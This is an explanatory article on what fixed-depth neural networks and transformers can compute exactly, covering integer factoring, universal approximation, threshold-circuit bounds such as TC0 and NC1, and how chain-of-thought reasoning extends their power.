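# Computational limits of neural networks on exact tasks, from arithmetic to integer factorisation

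## Computing, representing and learning an exact function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Many uses of such networks can tolerate some error. A program that mislabels one photograph in a thousand, for example, is still useful. An exact task, by contrast, is defined for inputs of every length, and each answer is either right or wrong. Examples include adding or multiplying two integers, sorting a list, and finding the prime factors of a number. Mathematically, an exact task is a function from finite strings of symbols to correct answers. There are infinitely many such strings, so no stored list of answers can cover them, and anything that solves the task has to follow a rule.

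Discussions of what neural networks "can" do often conflate three properties of a function. A function is computable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. It is representable (or expressible) by a given kind of network if some setting of the weights computes it, whether or not training would find that setting. It is learnable if a stated training procedure finds such a setting from a feasible number of examples in feasible time. For networks that an ordinary computer can simulate, any function that training finds exactly is representable, and any representable function is computable, but neither converse holds.

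### Factoring 8051

The simplest way to find the prime factors of 8051 is trial division, which tries 2 and then each odd number in turn until a division leaves no remainder. The 41st odd candidate, counting from 3, is 83, and it works because 8051 = 83 × 97. The search never has to pass the square root of the number (about 89.7 here), since two factors that both exceeded the square root would have too large a product. Trial division therefore always halts with the right answer, so factoring is computable. Checking the answer takes much less computation than finding it, since one multiplication, 83 × 97, is enough.

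The worst-case number of candidates in trial division grows exponentially with the length of the number being factored. In binary, 8051 takes 13 bits. Two more bits make a number about four times as large, which doubles its square root and so doubles the worst-case search. A 13-bit number requires testing at most 44 odd candidates, a 15-bit number 90, and a 17-bit number 180. For an n-bit number, the count grows roughly as 2^(n/2). Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the number of steps. Schoolbook multiplication meets this standard, at about n² steps, but trial division does not.

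A product of two primes, such as 8051, is a semiprime. Large semiprimes are the basis of RSA, an encryption system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978. The owner of an RSA key publishes a semiprime and keeps its two prime factors secret, and anyone who recovered the factors could decrypt the owner's messages. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, a Google DeepMind study of networks trained to factor, give 896 bits as the size of the largest RSA number that anyone has publicly factored. Trial division could need about 10^134 candidates for a number of that length. The number field sieve, the fastest known classical method for large integers in practice, does far better but still takes more than polynomial time. ("Classical" excludes quantum computers, on which an algorithm by Peter Shor would factor in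 polynomial time if the hardware were good enough.)

Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time classical method for factoring integers exists, but nobody has proved this. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, gave a machine-checked proof that a deterministic algorithm finds the smallest prime factor of every n-bit number within C_k · 2^(n/k) steps, for every k ≥ 1, where the constant C_k depends only on k. The best earlier bound for deterministic methods was about 2^(n/5). The new bound grows more slowly than any fixed exponential, but it does not establish polynomial time.

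As of early December 2026, no polynomial-time classical method for factoring integers was publicly known. It is harder to say what governments or companies know privately. On 25 November, after rumours about OpenAI and Anthropic, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation that either company had such an algorithm. A week later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new, unpublished discovery that affects encryption algorithms in current use. It declined to name the algorithms, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite listed a new attack on RSA as one of several possible explanations and said that no public evidence favoured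 any of them.

### Transformers and how training sets their weights

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as big functions composed of many small ones. A typical small function is a neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

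The transformer is the network design behind current language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes its computation step by step. The input is a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters; for the number 8051 they might be its four digits. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that it can distinguish 8051 from 8015. Each layer then performs two operations. The first is attention. For each position, the network scores the positions that position may draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. The second operation applies a small network of ordinary neurons to each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines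 the output, which may be a yes or no, or the next token of a text.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it uses the same number of layers for every input. A 400-digit number takes up more positions than 8051, but the network processes positions in parallel, so the longer number gets no more sequential steps. A language model generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the input and running another pass. It can use these repeated passes to perform more sequential steps by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it reads back before it answers.

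Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers and measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and those answers as a single number, the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer repeats these steps many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the network.

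A low loss on the training examples could come from memorising them, so researchers also measure test error, the share of wrong answers on examples kept out of training. O'Donoghue and colleagues set aside 1,024 semiprimes for each test and rejected any training example whose product appeared among them. Test error estimates how the network will do on new inputs of the same kind, but it cannot prove that the network is exact. Even a perfect score on 1,024 random semiprimes would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate of about 0.3 per cent. There are about 6.17 million pairs of different primes below 2^15, so even at this small size that rate would mean some 18,000 failures. The score also would not show how the network performs on longer numbers.

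### Two meanings of "fixed size"

A claim that a network "of fixed size" cannot compute some function may refer to either of two quite different objects.

A physical network has a finite number of weights, a finite number of bits for each, and a maximum input length, for which Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens. It accepts only finitely many inputs, so what it computes is a finite table. Every finite table is computable, and some network, perhaps a gigantic one, represents it. Therefore, no theorem can show that exactness up to a maximum length is impossible in principle. The obstacle is the resources required, which can be unattainable in practice. For example, a table of the factors of all 896-bit numbers would have more than 10^269 entries.

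Theorists usually study the other object, a network of fixed depth. They hold the number of layers constant and let the input grow without limit, much as textbooks treat a computer's memory as unlimited. Input length is then not a property of the network. Numerical precision usually has to grow too. If every number inside the network had the same few bits at all input lengths, each position's 1/n share of an equal average over n positions would round to zero for large n. Theorists therefore commonly assume a precision proportional to log n, which grows slowly (20 bits are enough to number a million positions). Some theorems also let the vectors lengthen with the input.

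A fixed-depth transformer has a constant number of layers, and in each layer attention over n tokens involves at most n² pairs of positions. The total work of a forward pass therefore grows polynomially as long as the vector size and the precision do. If one set of weights could factor integers of every length in one pass, simulating the network on an ordinary computer would factor them in polynomial time, and no algorithm that does this is publicly known. The same argument covers a model that runs a polynomial number of passes. Any reason to doubt that factoring has an efficient algorithm is therefore equally a reason to doubt that a fixed-depth transformer can represent it. Circuit complexity, the study of functions through the logic circuits that compute them, gives much tighter limits for a single pass.

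Neither description fits a finite network attached to an external memory. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that read, write and move on an unlimited grid of symbols. The network stays fixed but can use as much of the grid as it needs. After training on additions of numbers with at most three digits, the best of these networks passed tests on numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tried. However, the training data were step-by-step records of the procedure, which provide much more help than questions paired with answers.

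### What universal approximation guarantees

The result that people cite most often for the power of neural networks is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi proved independently in 1989. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, states Cybenko's version as follows. Let f be any continuous function on the n-dimensional unit cube, the set of points whose n coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be any positive tolerance. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer of h neurons,

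$$G(x) = a_1\,\sigma(w_1 \cdot x + b_1) + \dots + a_h\,\sigma(w_h \cdot x + b_h),$$

such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. Here w₁ · x means that the first neuron multiplies each coordinate of x by its own weight and adds up the products. The a, w and b are the network's adjustable constants, and σ is its nonlinear operation, in Cybenko's case an S-shaped curve. A later theorem by Leshno shows that the result holds for a continuous σ exactly when σ is not a polynomial.

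The theorem implies that some network can factor 8051. Every number below 8192 can be written as 13 bits, and treating the bits as coordinates makes each number a corner of the 13-dimensional cube. Some continuous function on the cube equals the number's smallest prime factor at each corner (or 0 at the corners for 0 and 1, which have no prime factorisation). By the theorem, some network stays within 0.4 of this function everywhere on the cube, so rounding its output to the nearest integer gives the exact smallest prime factor of every number from 2 to 8191, including 8051.

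But the same argument would work if the corners held random numbers, because it uses nothing about factoring. The network it yields has 13 inputs, so it cannot take a 14-bit number. The theorem assumes that inputs are bounded, but an exact task has no bound on its inputs.

The theorem also guarantees that some number of neurons is enough, but does not give that number. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) warns that it may be exponential in the number of inputs. Berzal recounts that Andrew Barron later proved a bound for one well-behaved class of functions. With H hidden neurons, the average (root-mean-square) error is at most C/√H, where C depends on the function, so halving the bound takes four times as many neurons. For exact tasks, the amount of computation the best algorithm needs is probably a better guide to network size. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves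 that any circuit of elementary operations can be compiled into a network whose depth, width and size follow from those of the circuit. Trial division for n-bit numbers can therefore be written as a circuit and compiled into a network that factors them, but the network's size grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2), and each value of n needs a new network.

The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist. As Berzal points out, this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find them or that a network trained on finite data will generalise.

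### Right on average and right on every input

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of learning exact tasks to the training objective. Ordinary machine learning seeks a low expected loss, which is the average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution. Exact learning, a notion they take from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s, requires a low loss even on the worst input. A model that makes mistakes only on rare inputs can therefore have a low expected loss and still fail at exact learning.

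György and colleagues give an example of a function that a single neuron can represent but that is hard to learn exactly from random examples. The task is to decide whether the first of two m-bit numbers is at least as large as the second. The neuron subtracts the second number from the first and outputs yes if the result is 0 or more. Raising this threshold from 0 to 1 gives a different rule, "strictly larger". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2^(−m) for random inputs. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 2^(m−1) random examples, every learning procedure, neural or not, has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of the two rules. For 50-bit numbers, that is more than 500 trillion examples. A learner that settled on the wrong rule would err on only about one input in 10^15, so no ordinary test would reveal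 the mistake.

The obstacle in this example is the choice of data. Including a few pairs of equal numbers would remove the ambiguity, so the result is evidence against random sampling but leaves open whether well-chosen examples would be enough. Other failures have more to do with the training procedure. György and colleagues cite a demonstration by Van den Broeck in which a transformer starts with weights that solve a logical reasoning problem exactly, but further training on instances of the same problem can make its solutions inexact.

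The evidence on whether networks can learn to factor comes from experiments. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that each bit added to the prime factors roughly doubled the training steps needed to reach the same loss. The work required by trial division grows at the same rate, since each extra bit in the smaller factor doubles the number of candidate divisors.

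## What a network of fixed depth can compute in one pass

A forward pass can do more total work on a larger input, but its number of layers is fixed, which is the tighter restriction. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, extra arithmetic within a layer does not make up for missing layers. The corresponding measure in circuit complexity is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations in a computation.

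### Circuits and four classes of problems

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate reads bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to running time if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so an exact task needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. If each circuit can be chosen independently, the family can solve problems that no algorithm can. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, give an example in which all computer programs are numbered, and the circuit for length n always outputs 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it does not. Each circuit is trivial, but no algorithm can determine the correct output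 for every n. Theorists exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that a single program with very limited resources can describe the circuit for every n. The classes below are uniform unless stated otherwise.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, or when at most k are. The majority gate is a special case.
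- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. TC0 lies inside NC1 because two-input gates can count n bits in depth proportional to log n, and a constant number of these counts in sequence still has logarithmic depth. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, since no AC0 family computes majority. Very little else is certain. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is unknown whether TC0 is smaller even than P.

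### Parity and addition in constant depth

Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Reading n bits in turn and keeping a running answer takes n steps, but threshold gates can compute parity in two steps.

To compute the parity of an n-bit string, the circuit has two gates for each odd number k up to n. One tests whether the string has at least k ones, and the other tests whether it has at most k. If the string has s ones, both gates output 1 when k equals s, and exactly one does otherwise. With m odd values of k, the number of gates that output 1 is m + 1 when s is odd and m when s is even. A final threshold gate tests whether at least m + 1 of these gates output 1. For the string 10110, k takes the values 1, 3 and 5, and four gates output 1, so the parity is odd. For 10010, only three do, so the parity is even. The circuit has depth two at every length and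 needs at most n + 2 gates. In the early 1980s, Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

Addition also looks sequential, because a carry can travel from the lowest digit to the highest. A circuit can nevertheless compute all the carries at once. Let a and b be the two numbers in binary, with positions counted from 0 at the right. A position generates a carry if both of its bits are 1, and it passes on an incoming carry if at least one of them is. A carry enters position i exactly when some lower position j generates one and every position in between passes it on:

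$$c_i=\bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j\wedge b_j\wedge\bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k\vee b_k)\Big)$$

When two binary numbers are added, a carry enters a position if both bits are 1 at some lower position and at least one bit is 1 at every position in between. For example, 83 + 97 is 1010011 + 1100001 in binary. Both bits are 1 at positions 0 and 6. Position 1 passes on the carry from position 0, but position 2 has two zeros and stops it, so carries enter only positions 1, 2 and 7. Each bit of the sum is the parity of the two digits and the incoming carry, which gives 10110100, or 180. A formula of fixed depth, built from ORs and ANDs, computes each carry, and the whole circuit needs roughly n² gates for n-bit numbers. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists addition among the operations that need no majority gates, so addition is in AC0, although the parity of n bits is not.

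### Multiplication and division

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-bit numbers adds up to n shifted copies of one of them. Threshold gates can add all n copies in constant depth, whereas adding them in pairs would take log n rounds. One way is to split the columns into blocks of log n. Within a block, each copy contributes a value below n, so the block's total is below n². The circuit finds the exact total using one threshold gate for each possible value. (A bit with weight four is wired into the gate four times.) A total below n² takes up at most 2 log n bits, so it extends only into the next block on the left. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side into one long number, and those of the odd-numbered blocks into another, and the carry formula adds the two.

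Multiplication needs the threshold gates because it can be used to count. To count the ones in 1011, write each bit as a pair of decimal digits, 01 00 01 01, and multiply the result by 01 01 01 01. The product of 1000101 and 1010101 is 1010203020201, and its middle pair of digits, 03, is the number of ones. The same method works in binary with wider spacing, so an AC0 circuit for multiplication would give one for parity, which is impossible.

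Division is harder. After scaling, the divisor y lies between 1/2 and 1, and 1/y equals 1 + (1 − y) + (1 − y)² + …. About n terms give n correct bits. Computing the powers requires multiplying many numbers at once, which circuits can do using remainders modulo many small primes. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero remainder is a power of 3. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, 4 × 5 corresponds to 3⁹, which leaves remainder 6, as 20 does. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents, which threshold gates can do. The difficult part was converting the remainders back into a binary number with uniform circuits. Hesse, Allender and Barrington published a solution in 2002, which put division in TC0.

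### How threshold circuits simulate a transformer

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a circuit family in TC0 can reproduce any transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision. They assume that the vector at each position has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can compute it with a lookup table, using one AND gate for each input and one OR gate for each bit of the output. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 for any such function. With 1,000 tokens and 20-bit vectors, the table has about a million entries.

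Let D be the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n such numbers, with rounding. The simulation then goes as follows.

1. A lookup turns each token and its position into the starting vector. This takes depth 3.
2. For every pair of positions i and j, a lookup computes the attention score from the two vectors. All pairs run in parallel, in depth 3.
3. For each position i, a threshold circuit adds the n scores to get their total, in depth D.
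4. A lookup divides each score by the total and multiplies the vector at position j by the result, again in depth 3.
5. A threshold circuit adds the n weighted vectors, in depth D.
6. A lookup applies the layer's ordinary neurons to this sum and the old vector at position i, in depth 3.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and take depth 9 + 2D. A transformer with L layers therefore needs depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200D. The input length does not appear in the formula.

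Chiang showed that transformers remain in TC0 when their precision is raised from logarithmic to polynomial. Lookup tables would be exponentially large at that precision, so his circuits do the arithmetic directly, using the 2002 result for division and a truncated power series for the exponential function in attention. To add numbers that may differ enormously in magnitude, the circuit groups those of similar magnitude and adds each group exactly. The group with the largest sum then determines the answer, except that the sign of the next largest sum can decide how to round.

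The proofs also became stricter about uniformity. The 2022 construction uses a program with logarithmic memory to describe the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened this to a program that can determine any detail of a circuit's wiring in logarithmic time, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). Chiang's bound also meets the stricter standard.

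TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that fixed-precision transformers cannot recognise the strings that consist of some number of zeros followed by equally many ones, although this task is in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that logarithmic-precision transformers capture all of TC0 if the vectors may grow polynomially with the input. Transformers can also capture all of TC0 with padding, which appends blank tokens to the input. The construction in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives each gate of a threshold circuit its own position and uses attention to fetch the gate's inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal also built transformers that evaluate any threshold circuit of a given depth if the circuit's description is part of the input.

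The bound is more useful for predicting which tasks will be hard for trained networks than which will be easy. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories, including this one, with the results of small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. For example, parity is in TC0, but their small transformers failed to fit even the training examples.

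The theorem also assumes that the computation at each position is simple. Altabaa and colleagues describe a rival theory in which positions exchange messages in rounds and can do unlimited computation between rounds. In that theory, a constant number of rounds is enough for everything in NC1. The theorem covers only a single pass, whereas a model that writes and rereads enough intermediate text can in principle simulate any computer.

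### Formulas and permutations of five objects

A Boolean formula with constants, such as Chiang's example (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), has a truth value, which here is 1. Transformers can represent the task of checking whether such a formula is well formed, but probably not the task of evaluating it. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that formula evaluation is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC1 into it. A TC0 method for evaluating formulas would therefore yield TC0 methods for every problem in NC1.

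A second complete problem is to find the final arrangement of five objects in a row after a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways. Following the instructions one at a time takes n steps. A circuit can instead merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that eight become four, then two, then one. Each merge is a lookup of fixed size, so the depth is proportional to log n and the task is in NC1. Nobody has found a way to do it in constant depth.

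With two objects, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With three or four, the problem splits into a few stages of counting modulo 2 or 3, which threshold gates can do. With five, it no longer splits this way, and rearrangements can simulate logical operations. Let S be the rearrangement (1 2 3 4 5), which moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and so on, with the last returning to place 1. Let T be (1 3 5 4 2) in the same notation. Performing S, then T, then S backwards, then T backwards produces (1 3 2 5 4) rather than restoring the original order.

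If we include S and its reverse only when a statement A is true, and T and its reverse only when B is true, the four instructions compute A AND B. The objects end up in new places exactly when both statements are true, because if either is false, the remaining instructions cancel out. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that such constructions can be nested to evaluate whole formulas. Each level multiplies the length of the list by about four, so a formula of depth proportional to log n becomes a list of polynomial length. Composing permutations of five objects is therefore complete for NC1 as well.

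This limit is surprising because a machine with only 120 internal states can do the task by reading the instructions one at a time and tracking the current arrangement. Tasks that a machine with finitely many states can solve are called regular languages, and Chiang cites a theorem of Barrington and colleagues that sorts them into two groups. Languages in the first group need only AC0 gates plus gates that count modulo a fixed number, and transformers with suitable position encodings can represent them. All languages in the second group are complete for NC1.

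### Whether TC0 equals NC1

Both of these limits hold only if TC0 ≠ NC1, which was apparently still unproved in early December 2026. Altabaa and colleagues treated it as a conjecture in October. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) described it as a major open problem to show even that some function needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits of depth two. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would settle that problem, at least if it covered non-uniform circuits, because it would show that some function needs that many gates at every constant depth.

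The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 did not settle the matter. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs on the same day. The proofs concern the permanent of an n × n table of numbers, which is the sum of the products obtained by choosing one entry from each row and column in every possible way. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes algebraic circuits of size at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor. This grows faster than any polynomial. But algebraic circuits can only add and multiply, and they may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not imply the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits and supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

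Lower bounds for ordinary circuits remain very weak. The Dutch news site WATTBA reports in *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026) that one followed from an intermediate step in OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication. Under this bound, the minimum number of gates needed to decide whether a list contains a duplicate grows slightly faster than the length of the input. Earlier proofs had established only proportional growth. Daniel Weis wrote out the full derivation and checked it by computer.

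For threshold circuits, though, a modest improvement on known lower bounds could be enough to prove TC0 ≠ NC1. Computing parity at depth d is known to require about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c near 2.41. In 2019, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that bounds of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would imply the separation.

Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but events in 2026 are a reason for caution about such expectations. Researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard logical puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows a little more slowly than n. Fortnow describes the algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational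 Complexity, 2026). Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation, then raised it to 96 per cent after the VP ≠ VNP result.

### Limits that need no unproved assumption

Some tasks are certainly out of reach for a fixed-depth transformer, whatever the relation between TC0 and NC1. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems take exponential time and cannot be solved in polynomial time. Its proof constructs one. Let D be the function that takes the text of a program, runs the program on its own text for 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and returns the opposite of its yes-or-no answer. (If the program has not finished by then, D returns no.)

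Suppose some polynomial-time program computed D. Adding meaningless comments makes the program's text longer without changing its answers. Once the text is long enough, the program finishes in fewer than 2^n steps. On that text D returns the opposite of the program's answer, so the program does not compute D. An ordinary computer can simulate a uniform TC0 family in polynomial time, so no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision computes D either. The same holds for a model that runs a polynomial number of passes.

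D is artificial, but the limit also applies to more natural problems. One is deciding which side can force a win from a given position in n × n chess with no move limit. This problem is complete for exponential time, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for D.

The space hierarchy theorem, the corresponding result for memory, shows that polynomial memory is strictly more powerful than logarithmic memory. Every problem in uniform TC0 can be solved with logarithmic memory. Deciding whether a statement such as "for every x there is a y such that …" is true, where the variables stand for bits, is complete for polynomial memory, so one pass cannot decide all such statements.

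Uniformity is essential here because the argument needs a single program that covers all lengths. It also matters for the permanent, which a theorem by Allender, cited by Merrill and Sabharwal, places outside TC0 when a program must be able to answer questions about the circuits' wiring in logarithmic time. Their 2022 bound was too loose for this theorem to apply, so they could only state the limit conditionally. The later, stricter bounds make it unconditional.

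The table below lists limits of both sorts. Horn satisfiability, in the second row, is the problem of deciding whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent with given facts.

| Task | Assumption behind the limit |
|---|---|
| Evaluating Boolean formulas; composing permutations of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Horn satisfiability; deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
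| Satisfiability of arbitrary Boolean formulas | TC0 ≠ NP |
| The permanent; statements with "for every" and "there is"; chess on an n × n board | None |

NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

### The position of factoring

Here too, checking a factorisation is much easier than finding one. Multiplication is in TC0, so one pass is in principle enough to check a factorisation such as 83 × 97 = 8051, however long the numbers are. Finding the factors in TC0 would require a polynomial-time algorithm, so the doubts about whether one exists also apply here, but nobody has proved that factoring lies outside TC0.

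Proving that factoring is outside TC0 would be a breakthrough, because it would also prove TC0 ≠ NP, which is still open. The problem of deciding whether a number N has a factor between 2 and some bound k is in NP, since the factor itself is a short proof. The hierarchy theorems do not help, because factoring is not known to be complete for any of the large classes they separate. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether factoring is in P, and Fortnow saw no good approach to proving P ≠ NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

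A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would remove the main reason to doubt that a transformer can factor integers in one pass. Showing that one pass is enough would still take a separate argument, because the algorithm might consist of a long chain of dependent steps. For example, Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which factoring methods routinely use, is efficient but performs its divisions one after another, and textbooks contain no constant-depth replacement.

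### State-space models and deeper networks

State-space models replace the attention used in transformers with a running state. At each token, a layer multiplies its state vector by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the token. In common designs, the matrix is either the same at every step or diagonal, in which case each coordinate of the state evolves separately. The state after n tokens is then a sum of terms that need only powers of one fixed matrix or products of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute all of these, so a fixed stack of such layers has the same upper bound as a transformer, even though the update resembles the step-by-step one that permutations require.

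The limit no longer applies if each token can select an arbitrary matrix. A 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones can represent any rearrangement of five objects, so a single layer can track the arrangement exactly over a sequence of any length. Such a layer is less parallel, because the obvious way to multiply n general matrices in parallel takes log n rounds.

A transformer can also avoid the limit if its number of layers grows in proportion to log n. Each layer can merge neighbouring instructions, just as the NC1 circuit does, so log n layers are enough to compose n permutations. With one round of merging per layer, 20 layers could in principle compose about a million permutations of five objects without error, so the theorem implies little about a particular network at moderate lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs.

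Networks of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve Horn satisfiability. With L set to log n, the simulation gives threshold circuits of logarithmic depth. Horn satisfiability is complete for P, so if these circuits could solve it, they could carry out every polynomial-time computation. Most researchers doubt that so much parallelism is possible.

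## What writing out intermediate steps adds

A language model can do more sequential computation without more layers by writing text and reading it back. Within one pass, information only moves upwards, so a vector in layer 5 can use the layer-4 vectors at its own and earlier positions but nothing from layer 6. Once a result reaches the last layer, no layers remain to process it. If the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the first layer on the next pass, and every layer can process it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. A network with L layers that writes t tokens before its answer can therefore perform about L × (t + 1) layers of sequential computation with the same weights.

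A model probably cannot compose n rearrangements of five objects in one pass, but it can if it writes n intermediate tokens. For each rearrangement, it writes the resulting order of the objects, which takes one token because there are only 120 possible orders. Each pass then only has to retrieve the last order and the next rearrangement and look up the result. The same method works for every regular language.

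Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Training on a chain of thought gives a network extra information as well as extra steps, so they included a control, in which the network learned to output the intermediate arrangements but never got them back as input. Without read-back, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Networks that did read back their steps solved the task with few layers. (For these, the score was how often the network predicted every token of a correct chain.)

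### One simulated step of a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed rule determines which symbol to write, which state comes next and which way the head moves, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. Every algorithm can run on some Turing machine, and a system that can simulate every Turing machine is called Turing complete.

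A Turing machine's tape has no maximum length, so a transformer cannot store it in a vector. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) instead uses the text as a log of changes. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves.

Consider a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. In the state "scan", it moves right until it reaches the blank cell after the last digit. In the state "carry", it moves left and changes each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it changes to 1 before halting. For the input 1011, or eleven, it takes eight steps:

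| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | scan, 1, right |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | scan, 0, right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | scan, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | scan, 1, right |
| 5 | 5 | blank | carry, blank, left |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | halt, 1, left |

Only the last column appears in the text, so the network has to work out the other columns. For a machine with one tape, the network would produce the seventh token as follows.

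1. The latest token gives the state, "carry".
2. The head started at cell 1 and has since moved right four times and left twice, so it is at cell 3.
3. The most recent earlier step at cell 3 was step 3, which wrote a 1. (For a cell that the head has never visited, the network looks up the original input.)
4. The ordinary neurons apply the rule, which is a finite table. In the state "carry", a 1 becomes a 0 and the head moves left.
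5. The network writes "carry, 0, left".

After the machine halts, a few more passes copy out the contents of the tape, 1100, or twelve.

The second and third steps are awkward for attention, because it computes averages rather than sums. At position i it yields h/i instead of the head position h, and the divisor differs from one position to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal get rid of the divisor with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. From h/i and 1/i, the network forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i), which normalisation turns into

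$$\phi_h=\frac{(h,\;1,\;-h,\;-1)}{\sqrt{2(h^2+1)}}.$$

The dot product of φ_h and φ_k is 1 if h = k and less than 1 otherwise. Attention scores are dot products, so the steps at which the head was in the same cell score highest. A small extra term favours the most recent of these steps.

A match gives a dot product of 1. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and registering the difference takes about 41 bits. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the cell number.

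### Power by number of tokens

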